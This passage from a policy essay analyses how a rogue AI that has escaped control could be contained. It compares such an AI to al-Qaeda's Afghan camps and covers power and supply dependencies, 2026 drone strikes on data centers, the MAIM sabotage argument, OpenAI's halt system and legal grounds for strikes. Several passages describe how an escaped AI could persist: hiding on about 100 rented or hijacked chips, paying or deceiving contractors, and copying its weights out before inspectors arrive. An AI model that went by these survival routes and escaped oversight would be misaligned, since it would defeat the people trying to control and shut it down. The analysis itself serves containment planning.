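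Backup generators would help only while fuel kept arriving. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would need about 600,000 litres a day, or about 20 road tankers. A 100-kilowatt site would need 600 litres a day, or three oil drums.

The table lists the other differences. Most of its entries are inferences, and the electricity costs are based on an assumed price of ten US cents per kilowatt-hour.

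| Need | Site with 10,000 chips | Site with 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The grid company can disconnect a known 10-megawatt customer | The site looks like an ordinary business and could use a generator |
| Cooling | Specialised equipment needs contractors | Ordinary air conditioning is enough |
| Spare parts | Suppliers can refuse a steady stream of orders | A few spare servers could last a year |
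| Network links | A few companies can disconnect the main lines | Many kinds of connection would do |
| Repairs | Technicians are needed almost every day | One person could visit every few weeks |
| Payment | Electricity alone costs about $9 million a year | Electricity costs about $90,000 a year |

These methods work at very different speeds. Cutting the power stops the chips as soon as the batteries and generators run out. Withholding parts might remove a quarter to a half of the servers over a year, which would be of little use against an AI that had to be stopped within a week.

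The available methods also depend on who is using them. The host government can order its grid company to disconnect a building, but a foreign government would have to persuade the host, sabotage the power supply or bomb a substation. The foreign government would have more control over parts, which often come from abroad.

A foreign government could also try to win over the staff. One technician could report which racks a suspicious customer was using, or switch them off. Al-Fadl's defection suggests looking for employees who feel underpaid, though a technician who does not know about the AI might need only a convincing explanation.

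A large data center is in some ways easier to shut down by cutting off its supplies than a camp was. The Afghan camps had few suppliers that an outsider could block, and recruits could train on rope ladders without electricity. But a site with 100 chips has much of the camps' resilience and is harder to find.

The owner of a hijacked computer pays for its electricity and repairs without knowing that this also keeps an AI running. A cloud company's technicians would likewise unknowingly maintain the machines that a rogue AI rented. Neither group has been recruited to a cause, so most would probably stop helping if someone told them about the AI.

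### Could robots do the technicians' work?

Companies are already trying to automate some of this work to save money. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing WIRED, describes tests of robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. The need for much the same jobs makes large underwater clusters impractical.

In late 2026 the data-centre robots still needed human help. They were slower than technicians and had to stop to recharge, according to the technology site tbreak. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* reports that robots already move heavy racks at Meta sites in Iowa and Virginia, but that the inventory robots used for inspections have trouble turning corners. Meta's engineers were still assessing whether they could trust a robotic arm to turn devices on and off.

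Microsoft has built robots that handle transceivers and clean optical fibers, and its stated goal is a data center that maintains itself. It says repairs by people can take from many hours to days, so a slow robot might still be useful if it could start at once. An AI that didn't need quick repairs could also use slow robots.

Designing the building around robots may be easier than building a robot that can do everything a technician does. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers sites in space, which technicians cannot easily visit. It recommends putting chips and storage in cartridges that a simple machine can swap, as in an automated tape library. Robotic arms would handle the power and cooling equipment. At least two arms should be able to reach every critical part, or one arm should be able to reposition another that has failed.

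A rogue AI could not easily convert an existing data center to this design without many people's help. The AI would also need replacement cartridges from a factory, so robots inside the building would remove only part of its dependence on people. The greater risk may be that companies build such sites for ordinary commercial reasons and an AI later gains control of one.

### Is dependence on people a lasting check?

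One view is that a rogue AI cannot get far while it needs people, because they can refuse to work for it. Evidence from large compute sites supports this view. These sites break down every few hours and need outside suppliers, and no robot yet tested at Meta can replace the technicians. An AI that wanted to train a more capable successor would probably need such a site.

The opposing view is that an AI needs only a few helpers and can pay or deceive them. Technicians often repair servers without asking what the servers are running. An AI that earned or stole money could hire a contractor by email, and a contractor who thought the client was a small software company would have no reason to refuse. One such contractor might be enough for a site with 100 chips.

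To define an extreme scenario, Vermeer supposes that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence might be able to survive without human maintainers. The robot trials suggest that today's systems could not, but an AI could do serious harm long before it was fully independent of people.

How much human help a rogue AI can rely on depends heavily on how long its helpers remain deceived. If a government announced which building the AI was using, many of the technicians there would probably walk out, and suppliers would cancel their contracts. The announcement would work poorly if the host government wanted to keep the AI, because it could order the staff to stay and send its own engineers. The government making the announcement would also need to know which building to name, and it usually wouldn't know this for small sites.

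Dependence on people therefore limits an AI's growth more than its survival. This limit is likely to weaken as robots improve, and even now it would not reliably stop a few copies from running on a hundred chips.

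## How quickly can a destroyed target be replaced?

An attacker who destroys a site gains only as much time as the adversary needs to get an equivalent one running. For an Afghan camp, that was probably a few weeks. Nobody seems to have recorded how long rebuilding took, but labourers could make mud walls and "rope ladders" from local materials, and recruits apparently kept training in Afghanistan after the 1998 strike.

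A data center costs far more than a camp. If an AI chip costs $30,000, filling a hall with 10,000 of them costs $300 million, not counting the building, cooling or power supply. The missiles fired at Khost were worth more than the camps, but a long-range attack drone probably costs no more than a few of the chips it can destroy.

Some of the equipment is also hard to get at any price. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and buyers often wait more than a year for one. Big customers usually reserve the output of the few advanced chip factories. An owner can order everything at once, so the item with the longest wait largely determines when the site reopens. A strike that wrecks the transformers but leaves the chips intact may do less lasting harm than it seems to, because the owner can move the chips to another building that already has power.

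Until 2026 there was little public evidence on how this works in practice. That year Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Iran began firing missiles and drones at targets in the Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it. On 1 March 2026, something hit an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Amazon said in its first notice, which 404 Media quotes, that firefighters had cut the power to the building and its generators while they worked, and that it was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

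The next day, Amazon confirmed damage at three sites. Fortune (2026) reports that drones had directly hit two sites in the Emirates and that one had landed near the third, in Bahrain. Amazon described structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Water can ruin servers that the explosion missed, so a small warhead may disable more equipment than it hits.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. A customer who spreads work across several zones can normally survive the loss of one, but the strikes damaged more than one zone in the same region. Bahrain suffered most. Tom's Hardware reports that drones hit Amazon there again a few weeks after the first attack, and that the last strike of the spring came in early April. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic,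 2026) reports that the April disruption took the whole Bahrain region offline.

Months later, cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The article also summarises a September Wall Street Journal report that Amazon was telling customers to move elsewhere and could not say when either location would reopen.

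On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. The affected sites were still offline a day later, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Amazon promised its Bahrain customers another update in early 2027 and does not seem to have announced a restart in either country by early December.

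Most of the customers' work came back much sooner than the buildings. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. The company had plenty of other buildings to offer them, and it plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Slashdot's *Iran Strikes On Amazon Data Centers Caused Permanent Loss of Customer Data* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica article saying that Amazon reportedly gave customers $150 million in credits after the first strikes.

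Hospitals, banks and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country by law. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers bound by such laws could not move to a working region abroad, so they had to wait. A rogue AI would have no reason to obey these laws. If it had kept a copy of its weights in another region, it would have been in the same position as the customers with good backups. If all its copies had been in Bahrain, the strikes might have destroyed it.

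The delay of more than six months does not measure how fast a company can rebuild a data center, because Amazon had little reason to install new equipment in a place that Iran was still attacking. Iran's repeated strikes in Bahrain resembled those Clarke had wanted on the Afghan camps. Repeated strikes probably work better against data centers than against camps, because each strike can destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

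### Russia and Ukraine

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said Russia had been intensifying its strikes on Ukrainian data centers since mid-September 2026. The institute thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026).

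On 23 September, drones damaged data centers and telecommunications sites in Kyiv, and about 100,000 households in and around the city had internet problems. *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the effects on two providers. Utels had its main network equipment in one of the damaged buildings but restored service to most customers within about two hours. Pautina temporarily lost nearly half its network because the attack hit several of its sites. Russia struck again that night and damaged equipment at two hosting companies, CityHost and MiroHost, according to *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026).

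Over the next two days, Russia hit data centers in two Kyiv office buildings. Datagroup said its site was damaged but all its services kept running from backup sites. Cosmonova had to shut its data center down, which interrupted broadcasts by several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports both strikes.

Ukraine attacked Russian data centers in October and said it was responding to the strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Its first known target that month was a site in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, a large Russian technology company. Drones started a fire at the site around 8 October, and Yandex suspended operations there.

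About a day later, drones hit a second Yandex site, in the Kaluga region. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point said its FP-1 drones had disabled several of the site's modules, or separate sections. Fire Point has an interest in claiming this, but Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that Russian state media admitted that several modules were out of service.

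The Kaluga site has a design capacity of 63 megawatts. At one kilowatt per chip, that could power about 63,000 H100s, but Yandex almost certainly has far fewer. Its supercomputers use the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, and the best of them ranks 101st in the world. Much of the site probably handles ordinary work for the company's other services. An attacker who judges a data center by its power supply could badly overestimate how much AI hardware is inside.

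On 14 October, drones hit a third town, Balakovo, where the state-controlled bank Sberbank has a data center beside a nuclear power plant. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, says that Sberbank's systems kept working normally, whereas Yandex's taxi and food delivery units had reported disruptions. A Russian military blogger said this showed how well Sberbank protected its property. Alternatively, the bank may have had less to lose there, because the supercomputer planned for Balakovo was not due to start until 2027.

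All three of Yandex's working supercomputers were at its damaged sites. By mid-October, neither company had said whether the strikes had damaged any supercomputers. It was also unclear how long the damaged halls at Sasovo and Kaluga would stay closed, whether Yandex had lost data there, and where it had moved the work.

If the chips did burn, Russia may struggle to replace them. Mikhail Klimarev, an IT expert, told Reuters that Western sanctions could slow replacement, because buyers have to find a seller who is not afraid of the sanctions, pay high prices and use indirect routes. Sberbank is negotiating with Chinese chipmakers, but one of its executives said Nvidia's control of CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program chips, is an even greater problem. Amazon can put new chips in another country without asking anyone's permission, so losing the same number of chips would probably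 hurt a Russian company for much longer than it would hurt Amazon.

### The limits of the wartime evidence

All the targets in these three campaigns were open data centers, and none is known to have held an AI that was trying to escape. The campaigns are good evidence that drones can disable a data center and that repairs can take many months, but they provide no evidence about how to find a hidden cluster.

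It is unclear how fast someone could replace a hidden compute cluster. The owner of a large one would have to buy thousands of chips again while investigators watched for such a purchase, which could take longer than replacing an open site. A small cluster would be easier to replace. A hundred chips at $30,000 each cost $3 million, and an owner who expected an attack might have a second container of them ready.

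### The case that AI projects are easy to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a year before these attacks, makes the best-known argument that force could hold back AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper focuses mainly on states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

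Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat whether it succeeds or fails. A rival that keeps control of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a rival that loses control of one would put everyone in danger. They therefore expect other states to sabotage the project before it is finished. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A government that knows its rivals would sabotage a reckless project may decide not to start one.

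Sabotage could begin covertly, with spies recruiting or blackmailing employees to tamper with a model's weights or training data, or hackers making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might mistake the damage for bad luck. If that failed, the attacker could openly hack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, and then bomb the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

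They also argue that defending a project is much harder than attacking it. No existing defense can protect a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and harder to expand, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also sabotage it during the years of construction.

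The wartime record supports the claim about vulnerability. Drones were enough for Iran and Ukraine, which did not need hypersonic missiles. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are now considering underground data centers, so the estimate of building times may soon be tested.

The record gives less reason to think that destroying a site would stop the project it serves. Amazon lost its buildings in Bahrain, but most of its customers carried on elsewhere. A country that lost its largest AI data center could also move the work to other data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to buy time for governments to agree on inspections. They do not claim that sabotage would work permanently, and do not think the standoff should last for decades.

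### How much time would strikes buy?

A model published in 2026 simulates attacks on the computing hardware of the United States and China. It starts from an estimate of how much computing work a country needs to train a superintelligence, then forecasts how many chips each country will have, how they will be spread across sites, and how quickly researchers will find better algorithms. It then removes some of a country's chips and calculates how much later that country reaches the goal. China begins with about 14 per cent of the world's compute, but its share drops to 9 per cent by the time of the attack because the model assumes that other countries partly cut off its imports, smuggling and remote access.

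It covers three scenarios:

- In the minimal one, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the factories that supply chips, but not both.
- In the medium one, it hits both at once.
- In the maximal one, it first destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute and then keeps destroying 90 per cent of whatever the country adds each month.

Hitting only the largest data centers causes very little delay, even if the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute. Hitting only the factories can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early, before the country has installed most of the chips it needs. The medium attack stays effective for longer, and the maximal one works best. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by three years at most. The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years.

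#### New chips

The effect of a single strike wears off quickly. Suppose that a country's stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as worldwide sales of AI computing power have, and an attacker destroys 90 per cent of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the stock after *t* years is 2.5^*t* − 0.9 times its size just before the strike. It returns to its old level in about eight months.

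The table shows how far the country would be behind its original schedule. The last two columns assume that the attacker also destroys 90 per cent of new chips, or that no new chips arrive. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the 2026 model.

| Time since the strike | One strike only | 90% of new chips also destroyed | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after | 2.5 years behind | 2.5 years behind | 2.5 years behind |
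| 6 months | 11 months behind | 2.5 years behind | 3 years behind |
| 1 year | 6 months behind | 2.5 years behind | 3.5 years behind |
| 2 years | 2 months behind | 2.5 years behind | 4.5 years behind |

Even constant bombing, as in the third column, keeps the country only two and a half years behind, because a tenth of a rapidly growing stock still grows rapidly. This campaign resembles Clarke's Delenda plan, but it is aimed at data centers and is far riskier because the target is a nuclear power with dozens of sites.

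#### Pooling what is left

A government under attack can take over the surviving chips and give them to its best AI company. Suppose that company owns a quarter of the country's compute and uses 37 per cent of its share to serve customers, as the 2026 model assumes. That leaves it with about 16 per cent of the country's compute for research.

If an attacker destroys half the country's chips and the government gives the company 90 per cent of the rest, all for research, the company has 45 per cent of the original total. That is nearly three times the research compute it had before the attack. If the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the chips, the company still has 9 per cent of the original total, more than half of what it had before. In the 2026 model, pooling the surviving chips almost cancels the effect of a medium attack.

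#### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. If they halve the computing a training run needs, each remaining chip becomes twice as useful. These discoveries survive bombing, and researchers can keep making them on whatever hardware is left, though more slowly. A country with no new chips might therefore fall behind by less than the last column of the table suggests.

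#### How far to trust the result

The model depends on forecasts of chip production and research progress, which are both very uncertain. It also assumes that the country under attack keeps building as fast as before. Private investors might refuse to fund data centers likely to be bombed. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that the Emirates revised their plans for AI data centers after the Iranian attacks. A government could fund the construction instead, but it might take time to decide.

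The model covers only attacks on hardware, so it does not refute the argument for MAIM, which relies mainly on hacking and espionage. But it weakens the idea that governments could fall back on bombing if those methods failed. The threat of a one- or two-year delay might not deter a government that expected to win the race anyway.

### Why a rogue AI is different from a state

The result for states does not apply directly to a rogue AI, which has no national supply chain. The United States could lose 90 per cent of its chips and still receive the ones it had already ordered. A rogue AI acting alone would have to get each replacement from someone who did not know they were dealing with a rogue AI, or did not care. It also could not order companies to hand over their surviving chips. It could hijack machines, but they would be scattered and poorly suited to training. It could still look for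 better algorithms, though it would have less hardware to test them on.

A strike might hold back a rogue AI's growth for longer than a state's. A state may be able to replace 100,000 lost chips in months, but an AI that lost a building with that many chips might never get another.

It would need far less to survive, however. A state that wants to train a superintelligence has failed, at least for the time being, if it is left with a few thousand chips. A rogue AI that only wants to keep running needs a few dozen, and it can rent them without rebuilding anything. At Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour for the 32 H100s that ran Kimi K3, replacing lost copies for a year would cost roughly this much:

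| Copies running | Chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | $560,000 |
| 30 | 960 | $17 million |
| 3,000 | 96,000 | $1.7 billion |

A criminal group could afford the first row and perhaps the second. The third would be very hard to pay for secretly, and there may not be that many chips available to rent. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce spare computing capacity is. A strike on a large site achieves more during a shortage, because the AI cannot simply move all its work to another provider.

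If a host government is protecting the AI, the comparison with states applies again, because the government can order chips, commandeer machines and rebuild the site. Its speed would depend on its access to imports. A country under sanctions would face the difficulties that Klimarev described, while a country with friendly suppliers might recover within a year.

MAIM is meant to deter a government from taking a risk, so the threat can succeed even if nobody carries it out. Once an AI is loose, the threat has failed, and the value of an attack depends on how much hardware it removes and for how long. But a delay of only months could be more useful against a rogue AI than against a state. A state would probably use the time to move its projects into protected buildings. If the AI had few resources, investigators could use the time to trace other copies, close rented accounts and warn the owners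 of hijacked machines.

### Chip factories are the narrowest point

Almost every advanced AI chip has to pass through a very small number of plants. A fabrication plant, or fab, makes the processor, and a packaging plant then joins it to its memory. According to the 2026 model, there are fewer than ten leading plants of these two kinds. By its estimate, destroying them would probably remove more than 90 per cent of the world's future supply of AI compute for years, even if the memory makers and ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, were unharmed.

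A fab is also slower to replace than a data center. It takes years to build, uses machines that only one or a few companies can supply, and needs experienced engineers to make the process reliable. The owner of a burned-down data center can order new chips from the fab, but the fab's owner cannot order new production from anyone else. In the table of delays, losing the fabs moves a country from the "One strike only" column towards the "No new chips" column.

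Attacking the factories would be a poor way to stop a rogue AI, despite their apparent appeal as targets. By the time anyone knew the AI existed, tens of millions of H100-equivalents would already be in use around the world, and it could run on a tiny fraction of them. Destroying the factories would limit how large the AI could grow later, but wouldn't shut down any copy already running.

Attacking these plants would also hurt the attacker, because nearly everyone who uses advanced chips depends on them, including the United States and China. Most of the plants are in Taiwan, and China relies heavily on Nvidia chips made there, some of them smuggled. A government that wanted to stop an AI from getting new hardware would do better to track and control the chips that leave the plants, so that the plants could keep supplying everyone else.

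## What would the host government lose by giving the target up?

Nobody would need to bomb a camp or a data center if the host government closed it first. Whether it does depends largely on what it gets from the target. The Taliban benefited a good deal from al-Qaeda, and they kept sheltering bin Laden through three years of threats and sanctions.

### The Taliban's bargain with bin Laden

When bin Laden arrived in Afghanistan in May 1996, he had little to give anyone. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money* explains that he had received about a million dollars a year until 1993 or 1994, rather than the inheritance of about $300 million that American officials believed in for years. The Saudi government then made his family sell his share of the family company and froze the proceeds. Sudan apparently took the rest of his assets. He needed months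 to recover, and he relied on the Taliban's goodwill in the meantime.

Bin Laden recovered by raising money, mainly from donors in Saudi Arabia and other Gulf countries. The CIA estimates that al-Qaeda cost about $30 million a year to run before September 2001. Donations covered nearly all of it, and part of the money went to the Taliban. The Commission's staff found no central fund, because al-Qaeda seems to have passed money on as fast as it came in. If the Taliban had arrested bin Laden, they would have lost the payments and had no large savings to seize.

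Bin Laden also supplied soldiers for the Taliban's war with Massoud, which mattered more to them than anything happening abroad. The Washington Institute, an American research group, wrote in September 2001 that his brigade had perhaps 700 men and was the only force available to the Taliban that could both fight at night and match Massoud's small, highly trained army. Assassins killed Massoud two days before the September attacks, and an Arabic newspaper soon reported that bin Laden had helped the assassins.

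Loyalty and shared belief strengthened the arrangement. The 9/11 Commission found that relations between bin Laden and the Taliban's leaders were sometimes tense, but that their foundation was "deep and personal". Mullah Omar had at least one subordinate executed for opposing the relationship. According to one intelligence report, bin Laden said that Omar had let him act freely in any country, provided he did not claim responsibility for attacks in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia. Those were two of the three countries that recognised the Taliban government.

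The Taliban would also have lost respect at home by surrendering a guest. After the missile strikes of August 1998, their delegates told the American ambassador to Pakistan that expelling someone who had sought sanctuary was against their culture. But at the same meeting they asked what would happen to bin Laden if he went to Saudi Arabia, so the custom may have been less rigid than they implied.

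### The pressure that failed

Saudi Arabia came closest to getting Omar to expel bin Laden. Omar had promised to do it, but he went back on his word in September 1998, and he and the Saudi envoy, Prince Turki, ended up shouting at each other. Saudi Arabia, one of only three governments that recognized the Taliban, then suspended diplomatic relations, and Omar still kept bin Laden.

The United States warned the Taliban that it would hold them responsible for any attack by bin Laden's network as long as they sheltered him. It repeated the warning in December 1999, and the 9/11 Commission found almost no sign of a reply.

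UN economic and travel sanctions seemed to work only briefly. As they were about to take effect in November 1999, Omar reshuffled his cabinet and hinted that bin Laden might leave, but at the end of the year his ministers agreed unanimously to stand by bin Laden. Omar cared little about foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims, so the sanctions threatened little that he valued. An arms embargo in December 2000 was better targeted, because the Taliban cared about their war, but Pakistan kept giving them military help.

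Pakistan had more influence over the Taliban than anyone else, since it controlled their oil supplies and their imports through the port of Karachi. Clinton urged Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to use that influence. Sharif offered instead to send Pakistani commandos after bin Laden, and the Americans agreed to help train them. The plan ended when General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October 1999. The American ambassador reported that Musharraf was "unwilling to take the political heat at home".

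Nobody tried to buy bin Laden from the Taliban, although the 9/11 Commission records that two senior American diplomats wanted Saudi Arabia to offer $250 million for him, more than eight times what al-Qaeda spent in a year. Clarke objected to giving such a "heinous" regime a huge grant, and the idea was dropped. The offer might well have failed, given how Omar felt about bin Laden, but it would have been a better test of the Taliban's price than any of the sanctions.

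On 20 September 2001, President Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, close the camps and let Americans inspect them. The Taliban asked for evidence against bin Laden and refused to hand him over. American bombing began on 7 October, and by the end of the year the Taliban had lost the country. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, may have cared more about protecting bin Laden than about keeping his government. He may also have doubted the threat, because three years of American warnings had led to only one day of missile strikes.

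### What are data centers worth to a host?

Data centers can matter to a government's plans for its whole economy. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. That would be almost five times the power of the largest AI data center known today, and enough for about five million H100-equivalents. The Emirates have revised their plans since Iran's strikes, so the finished campus may be quite different.

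Such projects also involve large investments. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* describes Gulf states moving money into AI to depend less on oil. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, and the two companies say they will spend another $1 billion on AI skills in the region.

Other businesses come to depend on the data centers. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, reports that the March attacks disrupted banks, companies and consumer services in the Emirates and beyond. Armed forces may also depend on them. Ukraine runs its battlefield management system on the public cloud, and the American military's Maven system runs on Amazon's cloud.

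A host would therefore have strong reasons to resist a strike, including that it could deter future investors. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, told Euronews (2026) that the attacks would probably reduce data center investment in the Gulf. But a rogue AI might also deter investors, which would give the host a reason to get rid of it quickly.

### Removing the AI and keeping the building

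A host can remove an AI from a data center and keep the chips, the power supply and the other customers, which make up nearly all of the data center's value. The Taliban, however, would have lost al-Qaeda's donations and night fighters if it had given the group up.

Sudan's position in 1996 was more like that of a data center's host. When bin Laden left, Sudan's government apparently kept his property. He was said to own 35 companies there, although some may never have been his and others barely made money. If Sudan could give him up for better foreign relations and a few weak businesses, a host government should find it easier to give up an AI and keep a data center worth billions.

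A willing owner can also stop its models much faster than any missile could. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks all the company's research jobs in which a model produces output. OpenAI says the system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the control system fails.

A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry about 44 gigabytes in 35 seconds, or less than 3 per cent of Kimi K3. An AI caught at the start of copying itself would copy little of itself if the halt also stopped the file transfer.

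The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI took much longer than that to notice what its agents were doing. The system covers OpenAI's own research jobs, so it could not stop a stolen copy on machines that someone had rented from another company. The operator of those machines would have to suspend the account or cut the power, then wipe the machines and check that nothing had survived. That might put part of the building out of use for days or weeks, which is a real loss but a small one compared with losing the building.

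This difference should make threats work better against the host of a data center than they did against the Taliban. The United States threatened camps that the Taliban could rebuild with mud and rope. A government with a large data center would lose a great deal if the building were destroyed, but little by removing the AI. The argument fails if the government does not believe the threat, or if it wants the AI more than the building.

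### Different kinds of host

A government that does not know about the AI has almost no reason to protect it. But it is hard to tell whether a government's ignorance is real. When an American delegation asked the Taliban to expel bin Laden in April 1998, they answered that they did not know where he was and that he was no threat to the United States anyway.

An inspection could settle the matter. The proposed treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require a member state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand from the treaty's governing council. In the meantime, officials from other member states could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which should stop anyone from removing thousands of chips. But these searches would not stop an AI from being copied out over a network, and a 10-gigabit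 connection could carry about 69 copies of Kimi K3 in 24 hours. If the target were a rogue AI, the host would therefore have to disconnect the site before admitting the inspectors. Asking the host to do so at once would also be a fair test of its good faith.

A deceived host is harder to persuade than an ignorant one, because it already believes another explanation. Its officials might think that the AI is an ordinary customer, or that a rival government has invented the story to damage their industry. The accuser would need evidence that it could show them, and showing it might expose a spy. A country that had already bombed a site like al-Shifa would find it harder to persuade them.

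A host that shelters the AI for money would lose that money by giving the AI up, much as the Taliban would have. But other governments could offer more than the AI pays, and sanctions should hurt officials motivated by money more than they hurt Omar. Clarke's objection to the $250 million would apply here too, since a reward for giving up one AI might encourage someone else to shelter the next. An AI that earned or stole enough money could also raise its offer.

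A host would most resemble the Taliban if it found the AI useful. It might use the AI to write software for its army or break into its neighbours' computers, and it would lose that help if it gave the AI up, even if it kept the building. Outsiders could offer it a commercial model of similar ability, whereas nobody would have offered the Taliban another brigade to use against Massoud. The offer would do little good if the host valued the AI for doing what commercial models refuse to do. The host might also believe that it had the AI under control. Omar limited what bin Laden could claim credit for, but bin Laden still brought on the war that removed Omar's government.

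Some governments would be too weak to act. In late 1999, Clarke's staff thought bin Laden would most likely go to Somalia if he left Afghanistan, and Clarke raised Yemen, with its vast uncontrolled spaces, as a remote possibility. Neither would have been a good place for a large data center, which needs a steady grid and technicians nearly every day. Weak governments are therefore more likely to host small sites, or a building owned by a general or militia leader whom the police are afraid to confront.

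A weak government can invite foreign police or soldiers in, which avoids most of the legal problems. Its consent lasts only while it holds power, as the United States found when Sharif lost power.

### When may a government strike inside another country?

The UN Charter forbids governments from using force against each other. Lawyers generally recognise three cases in which force is still lawful: the host consents, the UN Security Council authorises it, or the attacker acts in self-defense. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Council decision, so each could block authorisation of a strike on its own data centers.

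Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", without specifying who must have carried it out. The day after the September 2001 attacks, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defense in a resolution condemning them, and few governments objected when the United States invaded Afghanistan. But the law remained unsettled. In a 2005 case about Uganda's invasion of the Congo, the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces that no government had sent.

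Even if a victim of attacks by irregulars may respond with force, the irregulars are usually in a country that has attacked nobody. The United States and some of its allies argue that the victim may strike them there if the host is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them. The United States used this argument in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Supporters think the victim would otherwise have to put up with further attacks. Critics reply that the UN Charter contains no such exception, that many governments have never accepted one, and that it lets the state using force decide whether the host has done enough.

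Nobody has tested these rules on a rogue AI. An AI that had killed people by attacking a power grid might count as the source of an armed attack. One that had only stolen money or copied itself probably would not, so a government that bombed it would be acting against a future danger. Many lawyers accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against one that might come in a year or two.

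The attacker would also have to show that it needed to use force. This would be harder than it was in Afghanistan, because a host can easily remove an AI. A government that has never heard of the AI can't be called unwilling or unable to act until someone has told it and given it time to respond. But the AI might copy itself elsewhere in that time. The attacker would have a stronger case if it asked the host to disconnect the building immediately and the host refused.

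### When is a data center a lawful target?

A government with a good case for self-defense still has to choose lawful targets under the law of armed conflict, which binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Most of what lawyers have written about data centers concerns the Iranian attacks on Amazon, which *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes as probably the first direct military attack on a major American cloud company.

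The most detailed analysis, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, sets out the accepted test for a military objective. The building must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a data center is a target depends almost entirely on what its machines are doing now or are about to do. Neither a contract between its owner and an army nor past use is enough by itself. A center where an army once trained an AI stops being a target once the training has finished and the AI is no longer there. The same reasoning should protect the building where a rogue AI began, if no copy of it remains there.

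An attacker who is unsure whether a building is a military target must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting Iran's enemies. Just Security points out that the law requires an attacker to establish that role before striking.

Experts disagreed about how to apply the test in the Gulf. Boulanin thought the strikes were very likely unlawful because the sites were probably purely civilian. According to Just Security, the strikes were unlawful if no army was using the sites, but there is too little public evidence to say whether one was. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar quoted by The Intercept (2026), said that a center supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract is a lawful target. Nobody has shown that the damaged buildings did any work under that contract, so his view does not settle the Gulf case.

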